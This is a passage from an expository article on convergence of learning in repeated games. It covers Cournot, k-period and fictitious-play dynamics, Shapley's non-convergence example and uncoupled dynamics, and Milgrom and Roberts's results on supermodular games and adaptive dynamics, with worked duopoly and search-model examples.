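# Convergence of learning in games: supermodular games, contractive games and the learning rules each makes converge

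## Repeated play, best responses and learning rules

The theory of learning in games studies how players who play the same game repeatedly adjust to what they have seen, and whether their play ends at an equilibrium. Often it does not. Depending on the game and how players adjust, play can settle, cycle forever or run off to an extreme. Two properties of a game, supermodularity and contraction, limit where play can end up under large families of adjustment rules. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, proved the main theorem for supermodular games. Healy and Mathevet (2012), in *Designing Stable Mechanisms for Economic Environments*, proved its counterpart for contractive games while designing schemes for funding public goods.

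### Games and equilibria

A game consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff function for each player that assigns a number to every profile, which is a list of one action per player. We write mᵢ for player i's action and m for the whole profile. Player i's *best response*, βᵢ(m), is the action that maximises i's payoff when the others act as in m, or the set of such actions if several tie. β(m) collects the best responses of all the players. A *Nash equilibrium* is a profile m* that belongs to β(m*), so no player can gain by changing only their own action. Some games have an equilibrium only if players may randomise. A *mixed* action is a probability distribution over actions, while a *pure* action is a single action played for certain. With mixed actions, equilibrium is defined in the same way but using expected payoffs.

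A small example from Healy and Mathevet illustrates the definitions. Two players each choose a number between −100 and 100, and each player's best response is a fixed multiple of the other's choice, βᵢ(m) = α mⱼ. The payoff −(mᵢ − α mⱼ)² produces these responses. The multiple α is the best-response slope, which is how far one player's best response moves when the other's action rises by one unit. With α = 0.5, equilibrium requires both m₁ = m₂/2 and m₂ = m₁/2, so the only equilibrium is (0, 0).

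The definition doesn't explain how the players reach (0, 0). Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Learning and Equilibrium*, point out that rationality is not enough, even if it is common knowledge that everyone is rational, because this doesn't make the players' expectations agree. The paper also notes that play in experiments is often much closer to equilibrium after several rounds than in the first, which suggests that experience moves players toward equilibrium.

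A strategic player treats the whole sequence of rounds as one large game, and may accept a loss now to influence how opponents play later. A myopic player uses earlier rounds to forecast what the others will do in this round, and chooses the action with the highest expected payoff now. The theorems on supermodular and contractive games concern myopic players. Fudenberg and Levine give the usual defence of myopia: if a large population is matched at random and anonymously, an agent is unlikely to meet the same opponent again for a long time, so it isn't worth accepting a loss to influence that opponent's future play. The defence is weaker when the same five people keep playing together, and myopia is then a hypothesis about behaviour. But explaining convergence by supposing that strategic players are in equilibrium in the larger repeated game assumes at one level what was to be explained at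 another. Sandholm (2007), in *Evolution and Learning in Games*, describes an intermediate approach, in which players hold beliefs about each other's strategies for the whole repeated game and update them by Bayes' rule. Play then approaches equilibrium if the players' initial beliefs are suitably coordinated, an assumption that Sandholm judges not dramatically weaker than assuming equilibrium outright.

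### Three learning rules

A *learning rule*, or dynamic, maps the history of play to each player's next action, which may be random. Three rules are common in the literature and differ only in how much of the past they use to forecast opponents' play.

Under the *Cournot best-response dynamic*, which goes back to Cournot's 1838 study of oligopoly, each player expects the others to repeat their last actions and best responds to those actions. Under *k-period best response*, each player best responds to the average of the others' last k actions. With k = 1, this is the Cournot dynamic. Healy (2005) proposed the rule in *Learning Dynamics for Mechanism Design* to describe how subjects behave in public goods experiments. Under *fictitious play*, which Brown introduced in 1951, each player best responds to the empirical distribution of all the others' past actions, as if those actions were drawn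 from a fixed probability distribution. The play is called fictitious because theorists first thought of the procedure as a way for players to compute an equilibrium in their heads, without playing the game.

With the squared penalty, the best response to a distribution is the best response to its mean, which makes the arithmetic easy. This does not hold in general. The table shows all three rules in the linear game with α = 0.5, from a first round of (80, 40). The k-period rule, here with k = 2, needs two rounds of history before it applies, so its second round is the same as under the other rules.

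| Round | Cournot | Two-period best response | Fictitious play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (80, 40) | (80, 40) | (80, 40) |
| 2 | (20, 40) | (20, 40) | (20, 40) |
| 3 | (20, 10) | (20, 25) | (20, 25) |
| 4 | (5, 10) | (16.25, 10) | (17.5, 20) |
| 5 | (5, 2.5) | (8.75, 9.06) | (15.63, 17.19) |

In round 4 of fictitious play, for instance, player 1 averages player 2's past actions of 40, 40 and 25 to get 35, and plays half of that. All three columns approach (0, 0), but at very different speeds. The Cournot dynamic divides each player's action by four every two rounds. Fictitious play keeps the opening 80 in its averages, which shrink only in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds. After a hundred rounds the averages are still near 6.8, and the players are choosing about 3.4.

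### What counts as converging

In the table, the actions themselves approach an equilibrium, which is the strongest form of convergence. Much of the older work on fictitious play used a weaker standard, that each player's *average* play approaches an equilibrium. An example by Fudenberg and Kreps, retold by Fudenberg and Levine, shows how weak this standard can be. Two players each choose A or B, and both earn 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. Both use fictitious play, and both start out believing the other is slightly more likely to choose B (a weight of √2 on B against 1 on A), so both choose A. Seeing A tips the weights towards A, so both then choose B, and they keep alternating in step forever. Each player's frequencies tend to one half A and one half B, which is the game's mixed equilibrium. But the players match and earn 0 in every round, whereas they would each earn one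 half on average if they randomised independently.

A third kind of guarantee is *confinement*, which means that play eventually stays in a given set of profiles or converges to that set. The set might be all profiles between a lowest and a highest equilibrium. Play may keep moving within the set forever, so the guarantee is more informative when the set is smaller. If the set is a single point, confinement is the same as convergence of actions.

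### Why a whole class of rules

Milgrom and Roberts object to choosing the Cournot dynamic as the learning rule and then looking for games in which it converges. They find the dynamic "arbitrary in its specificity" about what people expect, and say it attributes "extreme foolishness" to the players. The linear game with α = −1 supports their objection. From (80, 40) the Cournot dynamic goes to (−40, −80), then back to (80, 40), and repeats this cycle forever. Player 1 expects player 2 to play 40, but player 2 plays −80. Player 1 then expects −80, and player 2 plays 40. Every forecast is off by 120, and although the pattern is obvious, player 1 keeps forecasting the same way.

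Averaging over more rounds partly answers the criticism that the rule is foolish, but the choice of k is still arbitrary. A longer memory can also stop play from converging. Healy shows how to construct two-player games that cycle for one value of k and converge for the values on either side of it, so a proof of convergence for one memory length is no evidence of convergence for the next. In the example for k = 2, actions lie between 0 and 1, and the best response is 0 if the other player's action is very near one half and 1 otherwise, so the only equilibrium has both players at 1. If both players start with two rounds of 0, the average is 0 and both move to 1. The average is then one half for two rounds, so both play 0 twice, and the sequence 1, 0, 0 repeats. With a memory of one round or three, both players reach 1 and stay there.

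People do not all learn by the same rule. In *Individual Learning in Normal Form Games*, Cheung and Friedman fitted a model of belief learning to individual laboratory subjects. Fictitious play described some of them well, the short-memory Cournot rule described others, and some fell in between. Models that gave every subject the same rule fitted significantly less well. Healy and Mathevet report that k = 5 fits Healy's public goods data best, but they too expect learning to differ a great deal from one environment to another. Better data may not settle the matter soon, because experimental data have little power to distinguish rival learning models, according to a finding by Salmon that Fudenberg and Levine cite. Someone who must predict where play will go, or design a game that people will actually learn to play, therefore wants a result that holds for every rule in some broad class.

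### Why the game must be restricted

Such a result cannot hold for all games, because even individual rules that are fairly sensible fail to converge in some. Fictitious play is one such rule. Robinson proved in 1951 that its averages converge in every finite two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, and Miyasawa extended this to two-player games with two actions each. In 1964 Shapley showed in *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* that the averages can fail to converge when each player has three actions.

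In his numerical example, each player chooses 1, 2 or 3. The row player earns 1 if the two choices match. The column player earns 1 if column's choice is one step below row's, with 3 counting as one step below 1. All other payoffs are 0, and in the only equilibrium both players choose each number with probability one third. Suppose fictitious play starts with both at 1. The row player stays at 1, and the column player responds by switching to 3. After enough 3s, the row player also switches to 3. The column player then moves to 2, and the row player again follows. Play moves through (1,1), (1,3), (3,3), (3,2), (2,2), (2,1) and back to (1,1).

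The runs get longer because new observations have to outweigh a growing stock of past ones before a player switches. If the cycle had a fixed length, the averages would settle at one third each. Apart from rounding, each run is as long as the previous run and the run three before it combined. The ratio between successive runs therefore tends to the number θ that solves θ³ = θ² + 1, about 1.466, and each stay at (1,1) is nearly ten times as long as the last one. The most recent run always makes up a sizeable share of the history, so the averages keep moving around the equilibrium at a finite distance. Shapley's proof covers a family of games with the same ordering of payoffs, and it does not depend on how players break ties.

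Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, attribute this difficulty to what the players know rather than to a defect of fictitious play. A dynamic is *uncoupled* if each player's adjustment may depend on everyone's current behaviour and on that player's own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. All three rules in the table are uncoupled, as is almost any rule we could expect people to follow when they do not know each other's preferences. Hart and Mas-Colell consider deterministic dynamics in continuous time, in which a smooth function of the current state gives the direction of movement. They prove that no uncoupled dynamic of this kind converges to Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games that have exactly one equilibrium. The result does not assume that players try to improve their payoffs.

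Hart and Mas-Colell's argument is short in one of their two examples, a game of Jordan's with three players and two actions each. Player 1 wants to mismatch player 2, player 2 to mismatch player 3, and player 3 to mismatch player 1. In the only equilibrium, each player mixes half and half. Suppose player 3's payoffs change slightly. To keep player 3 indifferent, player 1's equilibrium probability has to shift, say from 0.50 to 0.52, while the other two stay at one half. A dynamic that converges in the altered game must leave player 1 at rest at this new equilibrium. But player 1's own payoffs have not changed, and an uncoupled player cannot react to a change in somebody else's. Player 1 is therefore also at rest at 0.52 in the original game when the other two play one half, so player 1's own adjustment does not correct the deviation from 0.50. The same holds for the other two players. Every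 diagonal entry in the matrix of derivatives that governs movement near the equilibrium is then zero, so the eigenvalues sum to zero. They therefore cannot all have negative real parts, as the kind of stability that Hart and Mas-Colell require demands.

Hart and Mas-Colell themselves showed some of the theorem's limits in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (2006), which uses discrete rounds and allows random moves. Rules that depend only on the previous round still fail in some games that have a pure equilibrium. With a memory of two rounds, however, an uncoupled rule can reach a pure equilibrium with probability one in every finite game that has one. Each player repeats their action if everybody has just played the same actions twice running and their own was a best response, and otherwise picks an action at random. This is random search with a stopping test. Two players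 with ten actions each and a single equilibrium must happen to play it in two successive rounds, which has a probability of one in ten thousand on each attempt. With a continuum of actions, as in the linear game, uniform random draws would never hit it. The rule therefore does little to explain how people find an equilibrium in a few dozen rounds.

The other option is to restrict the class of games. Hart and Mas-Colell list several families in which uncoupled dynamics converge, including two-player zero-sum games and games that players can solve by repeatedly deleting dominated actions. They observe that a player who knows the game belongs to such a family knows something about the other players' payoffs, which is information an uncoupled player lacks.

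Supermodularity and contraction are two such restrictions on how best responses react to others' actions. In a supermodular game, a player's best response does not fall when the others raise their actions. In a contractive game, a change in the others' actions moves the best responses by less than the change itself, whether they rise or fall. In the linear game, the first condition is α ≥ 0 and the second is −1 < α < 1. A slope of 0.5 meets both conditions, a slope of 2 meets only the first, and a slope of −0.5 meets only the second.

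## Supermodular games

Topkis introduced supermodular games in 1979. He found conditions on payoffs under which players' best responses do not fall when others raise their actions. The conditions apply to any number of players, allow actions with several components, and do not require payoffs to be smooth or concave. The theory starts with orders on actions because the conditions depend only on which actions are higher than others, not on the distances between them.

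### Orders and lattices

A *partial order* ≥ on a set ranks pairs of elements but may leave some pairs unranked. It must be reflexive (x ≥ x), transitive (x ≥ y and y ≥ z imply x ≥ z) and antisymmetric (x ≥ y and y ≥ x only if x = y). In the usual order on profiles, m ≥ m′ means that mᵢ ≥ mᵢ′ for every player i. Under this order, (3, 2) is higher than (1, 2), but (1, 2) and (2, 1) are unranked.

The *join* of two elements, x ∨ y, is their least upper bound, and the *meet*, x ∧ y, is their greatest lower bound. In the component order, the join takes the larger number in each component and the meet takes the smaller, so (1, 2) and (2, 1) have the join (2, 2) and the meet (1, 1). A *lattice* is a partially ordered set that contains the join and the meet of each pair of its elements. The plane is a lattice, but the set of points with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 is not, because it contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) but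 no point at least as high as both. This matters for applications because budget constraints have this form. Yildiz (2010) points out in *14.126 Lecture Notes on Supermodular Games* that a budget set over three or more goods is not a lattice under the usual order or its reverse.

A lattice is *complete* if every nonempty subset, including infinite ones, has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound in the lattice. Finite lattices are complete, and so are closed bounded intervals such as [0, 1] and their products. The open interval (0, 1) and the real line are lattices but are not complete, because neither contains an upper bound for itself. A complete lattice has a highest and a lowest element, and the main proof starts from these two.

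### The four conditions

Write uᵢ(mᵢ, m₋ᵢ) for player i's payoff, where m₋ᵢ lists the actions of everybody else. Milgrom and Roberts call a game supermodular if it meets four conditions for every player i:

- **A1.** The player's action set is a complete lattice.
- **A2.** The payoff has a finite upper bound. It is continuous in the others' actions and upper semi-continuous in the player's own action, which means that it may jump up at a limit but not down. Both requirements apply only to limits along ordered sets of actions, such as a sequence that only rises or only falls.
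- **A3.** The payoff is supermodular in the player's own action: for fixed m₋ᵢ, uᵢ(x) + uᵢ(y) ≤ uᵢ(x ∧ y) + uᵢ(x ∨ y).
- **A4.** The payoff has increasing differences: if x ≥ x′, the gain uᵢ(x, m₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(x′, m₋ᵢ) does not fall when m₋ᵢ rises.

A4 makes the actions of different players complements, and A3 does the same for the components of one player's action. For example, if a firm chooses a price and an advertising budget, A3 requires that raising one never reduces the gain from raising the other. When an action is a single number, A3 holds automatically, because the join and meet of two numbers are those two numbers.

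Supermodularity is simple to check in smooth games. Suppose that finitely many players choose from closed bounded intervals, or products of them, and that payoffs are twice continuously differentiable. The game is then supermodular if each player's payoff has a nonnegative mixed second derivative with respect to any component of the player's own action and any other component of that player's or another player's action. The test does not restrict the second derivative in a single component, so payoffs need not be concave. In the linear game, the payoff −(mᵢ − α mⱼ)² has the mixed derivative 2α. The interval from −100 to 100 satisfies A1, so the game is supermodular exactly when α ≥ 0.

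### Rising best responses and fixed points

Topkis's monotonicity theorem turns these conditions on payoffs into a statement about best responses. Let a and b be two possible lists of the others' actions, with b ≥ a. Let x be a best response to b, and y a best response to a. The theorem states that x ∨ y is then also a best response to b, and x ∧ y a best response to a. To prove it, combine A3 and A4 into one inequality:

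uᵢ(x ∨ y, b) + uᵢ(x ∧ y, a) ≥ uᵢ(x, b) + uᵢ(y, a).

Since x is optimal against b, the first term on the left cannot exceed the first term on the right. Since y is optimal against a, the same holds for the second terms. The terms in each pair must therefore be equal, which proves the claim.

Let x be the largest best response to b. Since x ∨ y is also a best response to b, x ∨ y ≤ x, and so y ≤ x. The largest best response to b is therefore at least as high as any best response to a. By a symmetric argument, the smallest best response to a is no higher than any best response to b. Milgrom and Roberts prove that a largest and a smallest best response always exist under their conditions. Let β⁺(m) be the profile of all players' largest best responses to m, and β⁻(m) the profile of their smallest. Neither falls when m rises, though both may jump.

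Jumps rule out the usual proofs that an equilibrium exists, which rely on continuity. A theorem from *A Lattice-Theoretical Fixpoint Theorem and Its Applications* (Tarski, 1955) replaces them. It states that a nondecreasing function f from a complete lattice to itself has a fixed point, meaning a point with f(x) = x, and that the fixed points form a complete lattice, so there is a largest and a smallest one. To prove that a fixed point exists, let s be the least upper bound of all points x with f(x) ≥ x. For each such x, x ≤ f(x) ≤ f(s), so f(s) is also an upper bound and s ≤ f(s). Applying f to both sides gives f(s) ≤ f(f(s)), so f(s) is one of these points. Therefore f(s) ≤ s, which together with s ≤ f(s) gives f(s) = s.

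Tarski and Knaster proved a version of the fixed-point theorem for families of sets in 1927, and Tarski found the general form in 1939. The theorem needs the lattice to be complete, since Davis (1955), in *A Characterization of Complete Lattices*, proved the converse, that a lattice on which every increasing function has a fixed point must be complete. The theorem does not extend to decreasing functions. For example, f(x) = 1 − x has no fixed point on the set {0, 1}.

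A fixed point of β⁺ is a profile in which every player plays a best response, so every supermodular game has a pure Nash equilibrium. Topkis (1979) showed this for games with continuous payoffs whose strategy sets are closed bounded intervals in finitely many dimensions. For the same games, Topkis also showed that a largest and a smallest equilibrium exist and gave a procedure for computing them. Vives (1990) used lattice methods to establish the existence and order structure of equilibria in economic games without assuming that payoffs are quasiconcave (single-peaked), as older existence proofs had. The equilibrium set is also a complete lattice. Zhou (1994) gave a proof, and Yu (2024), in *Existence and structure of Nash equilibria for supermodular games*, corrected some problems in it.

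### Equilibria as bounds on what survives

An action is *strictly dominated* if another action of the same player earns strictly more whatever the others do. A player who maximises payoff never uses one. Deleting every dominated action leaves a smaller game, in which further actions may be dominated and can be deleted in turn. The *serially undominated* actions are those that survive every round of deletion. Milgrom and Roberts's central result (Theorem 5) is that each player in a supermodular game has a largest and a smallest serially undominated action, and that the profile of largest actions and the profile of smallest actions are both pure Nash equilibria.

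The proof needs one lemma. If only profiles between a low profile a and a high profile b remain possible, player i can discard every action that does not lie between i's smallest best response to a and i's largest best response to b. For the upper bound, suppose first that actions are single numbers. Let x be i's largest best response to b, and let z be any higher action. Against b, z earns strictly less than x, since otherwise z would be a larger best response. By increasing differences, moving up from x to z is no more attractive when the others play lower. So z earns strictly less than x against every remaining profile, and x dominates it. If actions have several components, z may exceed x in some and fall short in others. The dominating action is then x ∧ z, which lowers only the components of z that exceed those of x, and the extra step in the argument follows from A3. The lower bound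 follows by the same argument with the order reversed.

The theorem comes from applying the lemma over and over:

1. Let h(0) be the highest profile in the game and l(0) the lowest. Define h(k+1) = β⁺(h(k)) and l(k+1) = β⁻(l(k)).
2. No profile is higher than h(0), so h(1) ≤ h(0). Since β⁺ is nondecreasing, h(2) = β⁺(h(1)) ≤ β⁺(h(0)) = h(1), and each later term is likewise no higher than the one before. The sequence l(k) rises in the same way. By completeness the two sequences have limits, h and l.
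3. By the lemma, everything that survives k rounds of deletion lies between l(k) and h(k). Every serially undominated profile therefore lies between l and h.
4. At each step, a player's part of h(k+1) earns at least as much as any alternative against the others' part of h(k). The continuity condition A2 carries this inequality to the limit, so each player's part of h is a best response to the rest of h. Thus h is a Nash equilibrium, and so is l.
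5. Deletion never removes an action that belongs to a pure equilibrium. So h and l themselves survive, and the bounds cannot be any tighter.

Without A2, the sequence could converge to a profile that is not an equilibrium. If the largest best responses exist, Tarski's theorem still guarantees a largest equilibrium below that profile, but the iteration would not reach it.

Topkis's procedure had already computed h and l as the extreme equilibria. The new result is that they also bound all serially undominated actions. Mixed equilibria and correlated equilibria, in which players may condition their actions on related private signals, put probability only on serially undominated actions. *Rationalizable* actions, those a player could justify by some belief about opponents who can justify their own actions in turn, are serially undominated as well. Play under any of these solution concepts therefore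 lies between l and h, and Milgrom and Roberts show that a broad class of learning rules eventually leads to play in the same range. If the game has only one pure equilibrium, l and h coincide and the game is dominance solvable. In a symmetric game, it is enough to show that there is only one *symmetric* equilibrium, because h and l are then both symmetric.

The deletion argument depends on bounded action sets. If the players in the linear game with α = 0.5 could choose any real number, each number would be the best response to its double, so no action would be dominated and deletion would remove nothing, even though (0, 0) would still be the only equilibrium. Yildiz makes the same point with an employer who supplies capital and a worker who supplies labour. If neither input has an upper limit, every input level is rationalizable. If both do, deletion removes every level above the larger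 of the two equilibria.

### A price duopoly

Two firms sell similar products that cost nothing to make. Each sets a price between 0 and 12 and sells 12 − 2pᵢ + pⱼ units, so it sells more when its rival charges more. The profit pᵢ(12 − 2pᵢ + pⱼ) has a positive mixed derivative, 1, so the game is supermodular. The derivative of profit with respect to the firm's own price is 12 − 4pᵢ + pⱼ, and setting it to zero gives the best response (12 + pⱼ)/4. The only equilibrium is a price of 4 for both firms.

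In the first round, the highest price a firm could face is 12, and its best response to that is 6. Against 12, a price of 7 would earn 70, while a price of 6 would earn 72. The gap widens when the rival charges less. If the rival charges 4, a price of 7 earns 14 and a price of 6 earns 24. This eliminates every price above 6. The lowest price a firm could face is 0, and its best response to that is 3, which similarly rules out every price below 3. Each firm now faces a price between 3 and 6, which narrows the range again.

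| Rounds of deletion | Lowest surviving price | Highest surviving price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12 |
| 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 3.75 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 3.94 | 4.125 |
| 4 | 3.98 | 4.03 |

Each round divides the distance to 4 by four, because the best-response slope is one quarter. (The demand formula gives negative sales at some prices, such as 12 against 0, but only when a firm charges more than 6, and the first round removes all such prices.)

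### Several equilibria

The theorem is much less informative when the extreme equilibria are far apart. A search model that goes back to Diamond shows how this can happen. Each of many traders chooses an effort a between 0 and 1 at a cost of a²/2, and finds a trading partner with probability a·g(ā), where ā is the average effort of the others and g is an increasing function. A match is worth θ. The best response is θg(ā), which increases with the average effort of the others.

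With the S-shaped function g(ā) = 3ā² − 2ā³ and θ = 1, everyone's equilibrium effort solves a = 3a² − 2a³, so the equilibrium efforts are 0, 1/2 and 1. The corresponding payoffs are 0, 1/8 and 1/2. All traders therefore rank the equilibria the same way, but none can gain by leaving the worst one unilaterally. The lowest and highest possible efforts are both equilibria, so deletion removes nothing. The same is true of the linear game with α = 2, where (−100, −100), (0, 0) and (100, 100) are all equilibria. Milgrom and Roberts acknowledge that their result is of little help in such games.

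Even then, we can predict how the largest and smallest equilibria move when a parameter t changes. Suppose t has increasing differences with each player's action, meaning that a rise in t never lowers the gain from a higher action. By Milgrom and Roberts's comparative-statics theorem, a rise in t then never lowers either equilibrium. This follows from Topkis's theorem, by which a higher t never lowers β⁺ or β⁻ at any profile, and so never lowers any term of the two sequences or their limits.

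If firm 1's unit cost in the price duopoly rose from 0 to 3 and firm 2 kept its price at 4, firm 1 would charge 5.5. But firm 2 responds by raising its price too, and the new equilibrium prices are 5.6 for firm 1 and 4.4 for firm 2, whose costs have not changed. Vives (2007), in *Games of Strategic Complementarities*, calls this amplification a multiplier effect.

Equilibria between the smallest and the largest may fall when the incentive to take higher actions rises. If the value of a match in the search model rises from 0.9 to 1, the largest equilibrium effort goes from 0.83 to 1 and the smallest stays at 0, but the middle one falls from 0.67 to 0.5. Yildiz uses the search model as a counterexample to the idea that more valuable matches must lead to more search. However, the middle equilibrium is unstable. If average effort is slightly above it, best responses are higher still, and play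 moves away.

By the accompanying welfare theorem, if each player's payoff rises with the others' actions, as in the search model and the price duopoly, every player weakly prefers a higher equilibrium to a lower one. The largest equilibrium is the best one for all players, but it need not be efficient. The duopoly firms earn 32 each at the equilibrium price of 4, and would earn 36 each if both charged 6. If payoffs rise with the others' actions for some players and fall for the rest, the largest equilibrium is the best one for the first group and the worst for the second.

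### Rescaling payoffs and reversing orders

A game that fails the four conditions as written may satisfy them once its payoffs are transformed. The arguments above use only comparisons between a player's payoffs, such as whether one action earns more than another, and any increasing transformation, such as taking logarithms, preserves these comparisons. It is therefore enough for the conditions to hold after one such transformation. Supermodularity itself may not be preserved. In an example of Yildiz's, a function takes the value 3 at (1, 1), 1 at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 0 at (0, 0). It is supermodular because 3 + 0 exceeds 1 + 1, but its square root is not, because √3 + 0 is less than 1 + 1.

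Milgrom and Roberts analyze price competition among any number of firms with constant unit costs by taking the logarithm of each firm's profit. This equals log(pᵢ − cᵢ) plus the logarithm of the firm's demand, and only the demand term depends on rivals' prices. The transformed game is supermodular if the elasticity of a firm's demand does not rise when its rivals raise their prices. Linear, logit and constant-elasticity demand all satisfy this condition, and Milgrom and Roberts prove that the equilibrium is unique in each case.

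*Strategic complementarity in games* (Vives and Vravosinos, 2024) cites a study of Belgian manufacturing by Amiti and colleagues that found strong complementarity in pricing among large firms and none among small ones. A response of zero is still compatible with increasing differences, which rule out only negative responses.

We can also choose the order on actions. In Cournot duopoly, two firms choose quantities q₁ and q₂, and the price is, for example, 12 − q₁ − q₂. With zero costs, firm i's profit is qᵢ(12 − q₁ − q₂), whose mixed derivative is −1. Each firm produces less when the other produces more, so A4 fails. If we write firm 2's action as −q₂, so that a higher action means producing less, both mixed derivatives become +1 and the game is supermodular. With quantities between 0 and 12, the highest profile in the new order is q₁ = 12 and q₂ = 0. Iterating best responses from there gives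 (6, 0), (6, 3), (4.5, 3), (4.5, 3.75) and so on, converging to the equilibrium (4, 4). The new order also changes what the welfare theorem implies. If a duopoly reordered this way has several equilibria, firm 1's favorite is the one in which it produces most and firm 2 produces least, and this is firm 2's least favorite.

Reversing the order on some firms' quantities does not make the game supermodular when three firms all compete with each other. Each firm's order is either the usual one or the reverse, so at least two firms share the same order, and the mixed derivative between those two remains −1. The theorem's conclusion that the bounds on what survives deletion are equilibria can also fail. If the price is 12 minus the total quantity, each firm's best response is half of 12 minus the other two firms' output, and in the only equilibrium each produces 3. The first round of deletion removes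 quantities above 6. The other two firms together may then produce anything from 0 to 12, so every quantity from 0 to 6 is a best response to some combined output, and deletion stops. The bounds 0 and 6 are not equilibria, because each firm would rather produce 6 if the others produce 0, and 0 if the others each produce 6. Amir (2019), in *Supermodularity and Complementarity in Economic Theory*, credits the general result to Roy and Sabarwal: when all best responses decrease, there are still bounds on what survives deletion, but they need not be Nash equilibria.

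Cournot competition with many firms can have an equilibrium for a different reason. Vives and Vravosinos describe results for games in which each player's payoff depends on the others only through the sum of their actions. In these games, an equilibrium exists if best responses decrease in the others' total and satisfy a continuity condition, and it is unique if the slope of the best responses also stays above −1. The slope in the three-firm example is −½, so its equilibrium is unique, but Cournot best responses that start from zero output alternate between 0 and 6 forever.

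The size of the class of supermodular games depends on how the order on actions is chosen. Under the natural order, the class is fairly narrow, because in many games best responses fall or change direction as opponents' actions increase. Vives and Vravosinos note that most games would qualify if the analyst could construct the order after finding the equilibria, but they consider this of little practical use because such weak complementarity has little predictive power by itself.

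## Adaptive dynamics and what supermodularity guarantees

A player has to know the other players' payoffs to delete dominated actions round after round. Milgrom and Roberts show that players without this knowledge still end up between the smallest and largest equilibria if they respond in a minimally sensible way to recent play. Their Theorem 8 covers every learning process that satisfies a single condition, A6.

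### Condition A6

Let m(t) be the profile that the players choose at date t, and let P(T, t) be the set of profiles they have chosen from date T up to, but not including, t. The lowest actions that the players have used in that time form the profile inf P(T, t), and the highest form sup P(T, t). The interval between the two contains every profile in which each player stays within their own recent range. A player's *undominated responses* to a set S of profiles are the actions that no other single action strictly beats against every profile in S. Write Ū(S) for the smallest interval that contains all players' undominated responses to S. The process is an *adaptive dynamic* if

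for every T there is a later T′ such that, for all t ≥ T′, m(t) ∈ Ū([inf P(T, t), sup P(T, t)]).

"For every T" means that whatever date we pick, players must eventually be able to justify their choices without using anything that happened before it. "There is a later T′" gives them a delay, which may depend on T and has no upper limit. "For all t ≥ T′" means that they must meet this requirement at every date from T′ on. No part of the history can therefore influence play forever. The evidence they may use runs from T to t, so it has no fixed length and grows with t. Players may keep using very old observations, as long as each one eventually stops making a difference.

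In a supermodular game, the lemma behind the deletion theorem turns A6 into two inequalities, β⁻(inf P(T, t)) ≤ m(t) ≤ β⁺(sup P(T, t)). In the price duopoly, where the best response is (12 + pⱼ)/4, suppose both firms have charged between 4 and 8 since date T. A6 then allows each to charge anything from 4 to 5.

The condition is weak in several ways. Milgrom and Roberts give the example of a firm whose two rivals have charged (2, 5) on some dates and (3, 4) on others. The firm may best respond to any probability distribution over prices between 2 and 3 for the first rival and between 4 and 5 for the second. It may even expect them to charge (3, 5), although they have never charged those prices together. Players may also choose any action between two justified actions, even if it would not be optimal under any belief. Different players may follow different rules and may change them over time.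 They don't need to hold beliefs, since A6 restricts only their actions. Time can be discrete or continuous.

The Cournot dynamic satisfies A6 with T′ = T + 1, because from that date on m(t − 1) belongs to P(T, t), and an action that is optimal against some profile in a set cannot be dominated over the whole set. For k-period best response, T′ = T + k works, because the last k profiles then all belong to P(T, t) and their average lies between the lowest and highest actions in it.

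In any game with unique best responses, A6 also implies that play can settle only at an equilibrium. If the players stay at one profile m from some date on, the recent range contains only m once T is late enough. The only undominated response to m is β(m), so m must equal β(m) and is therefore an equilibrium.

### What to check for fictitious play and Bayesian learning

Fictitious play takes more work because the player's forecast averages over the whole past. At date t, the rounds before T still have a weight of (T − 1)/(t − 1) in that forecast. We have to check that, when t is large, this weight is too small to make a dominated action look attractive.

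In a finite game it cannot. Suppose payoffs are scaled so that no two of a player's payoffs differ by more than 1, and one action yields at least δ less than another against every profile in the recent range. If the player gives weight w to profiles outside that range, the action's expected payoff is still lower by at least (1 − w)δ − w, which is positive when w is below δ/(1 + δ). Because there are finitely many actions and ranges, a single δ works for all of them, and the weight on old rounds eventually falls below this threshold. With δ = 0.1 and T = 11, this happens at round 112.

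With a continuum of actions there may be no such δ. Take the linear game, where player 1's best response is half of player 2's choice, but let player 2's best response always be 0. Suppose player 2 opens with 80 and plays 0 from round 2 on. Under fictitious play, player 1 chooses 40/(t − 1) in round t, which is always above 0, while the only undominated response to what player 2 has done since round 2 is 0. This process violates a strict reading of A6, although Milgrom and Roberts list fictitious play among the adaptive dynamics without qualification. Play still converges to (0, 0). More generally, if best responses are single-valued and continuous, the proof of the theorem still works for processes that only come arbitrarily close to the justified range.

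In *Learning Mixed Equilibria*, Fudenberg and Kreps (1992) apply Milgrom and Roberts's idea to forecasts instead of choices. They call a player's forecasts adaptive if, for every ε > 0 and every date T, the player assigns, from some later date onward, a total probability of at most ε to the profiles that opponents have not played since T. Their examples include the Cournot forecast, exponentially weighted averages of past play, fictitious play, and a cruder rule that treats every action seen in at least one percent of rounds as equally likely.

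Whether a Bayesian player's forecasts are adaptive depends on the prior. Fictitious play is a case of Bayesian learning in which each player believes that the opponent uses the same unknown mixed action in every round. The prior is a Dirichlet distribution, which acts like a set of imaginary earlier observations, so real observations eventually outweigh it. But if a player is certain from the start that the opponent chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin in every round, Bayes' rule never changes the forecast. The player still assigns probability one half to an action that the opponent stopped playing long ago.

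Fudenberg and Kreps also show why forecasts about several opponents can be correlated, as A6 allows. A player may believe that two opponents randomise independently but be unsure which mixed actions they use. If the player thinks the two probably use similar ones, then after seeing one choose a high action, the player will consider a high action by the other more likely.

### The theorem and its corollaries

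Two sequences bound iterated deletion, h(k+1) = β⁺(h(k)) starting from the highest profile and l(k+1) = β⁻(l(k)) starting from the lowest. Theorem 8 states that for every adaptive dynamic in a supermodular game and every k, there is a date T_k such that l(k) ≤ m(t) ≤ h(k) for all t ≥ T_k.

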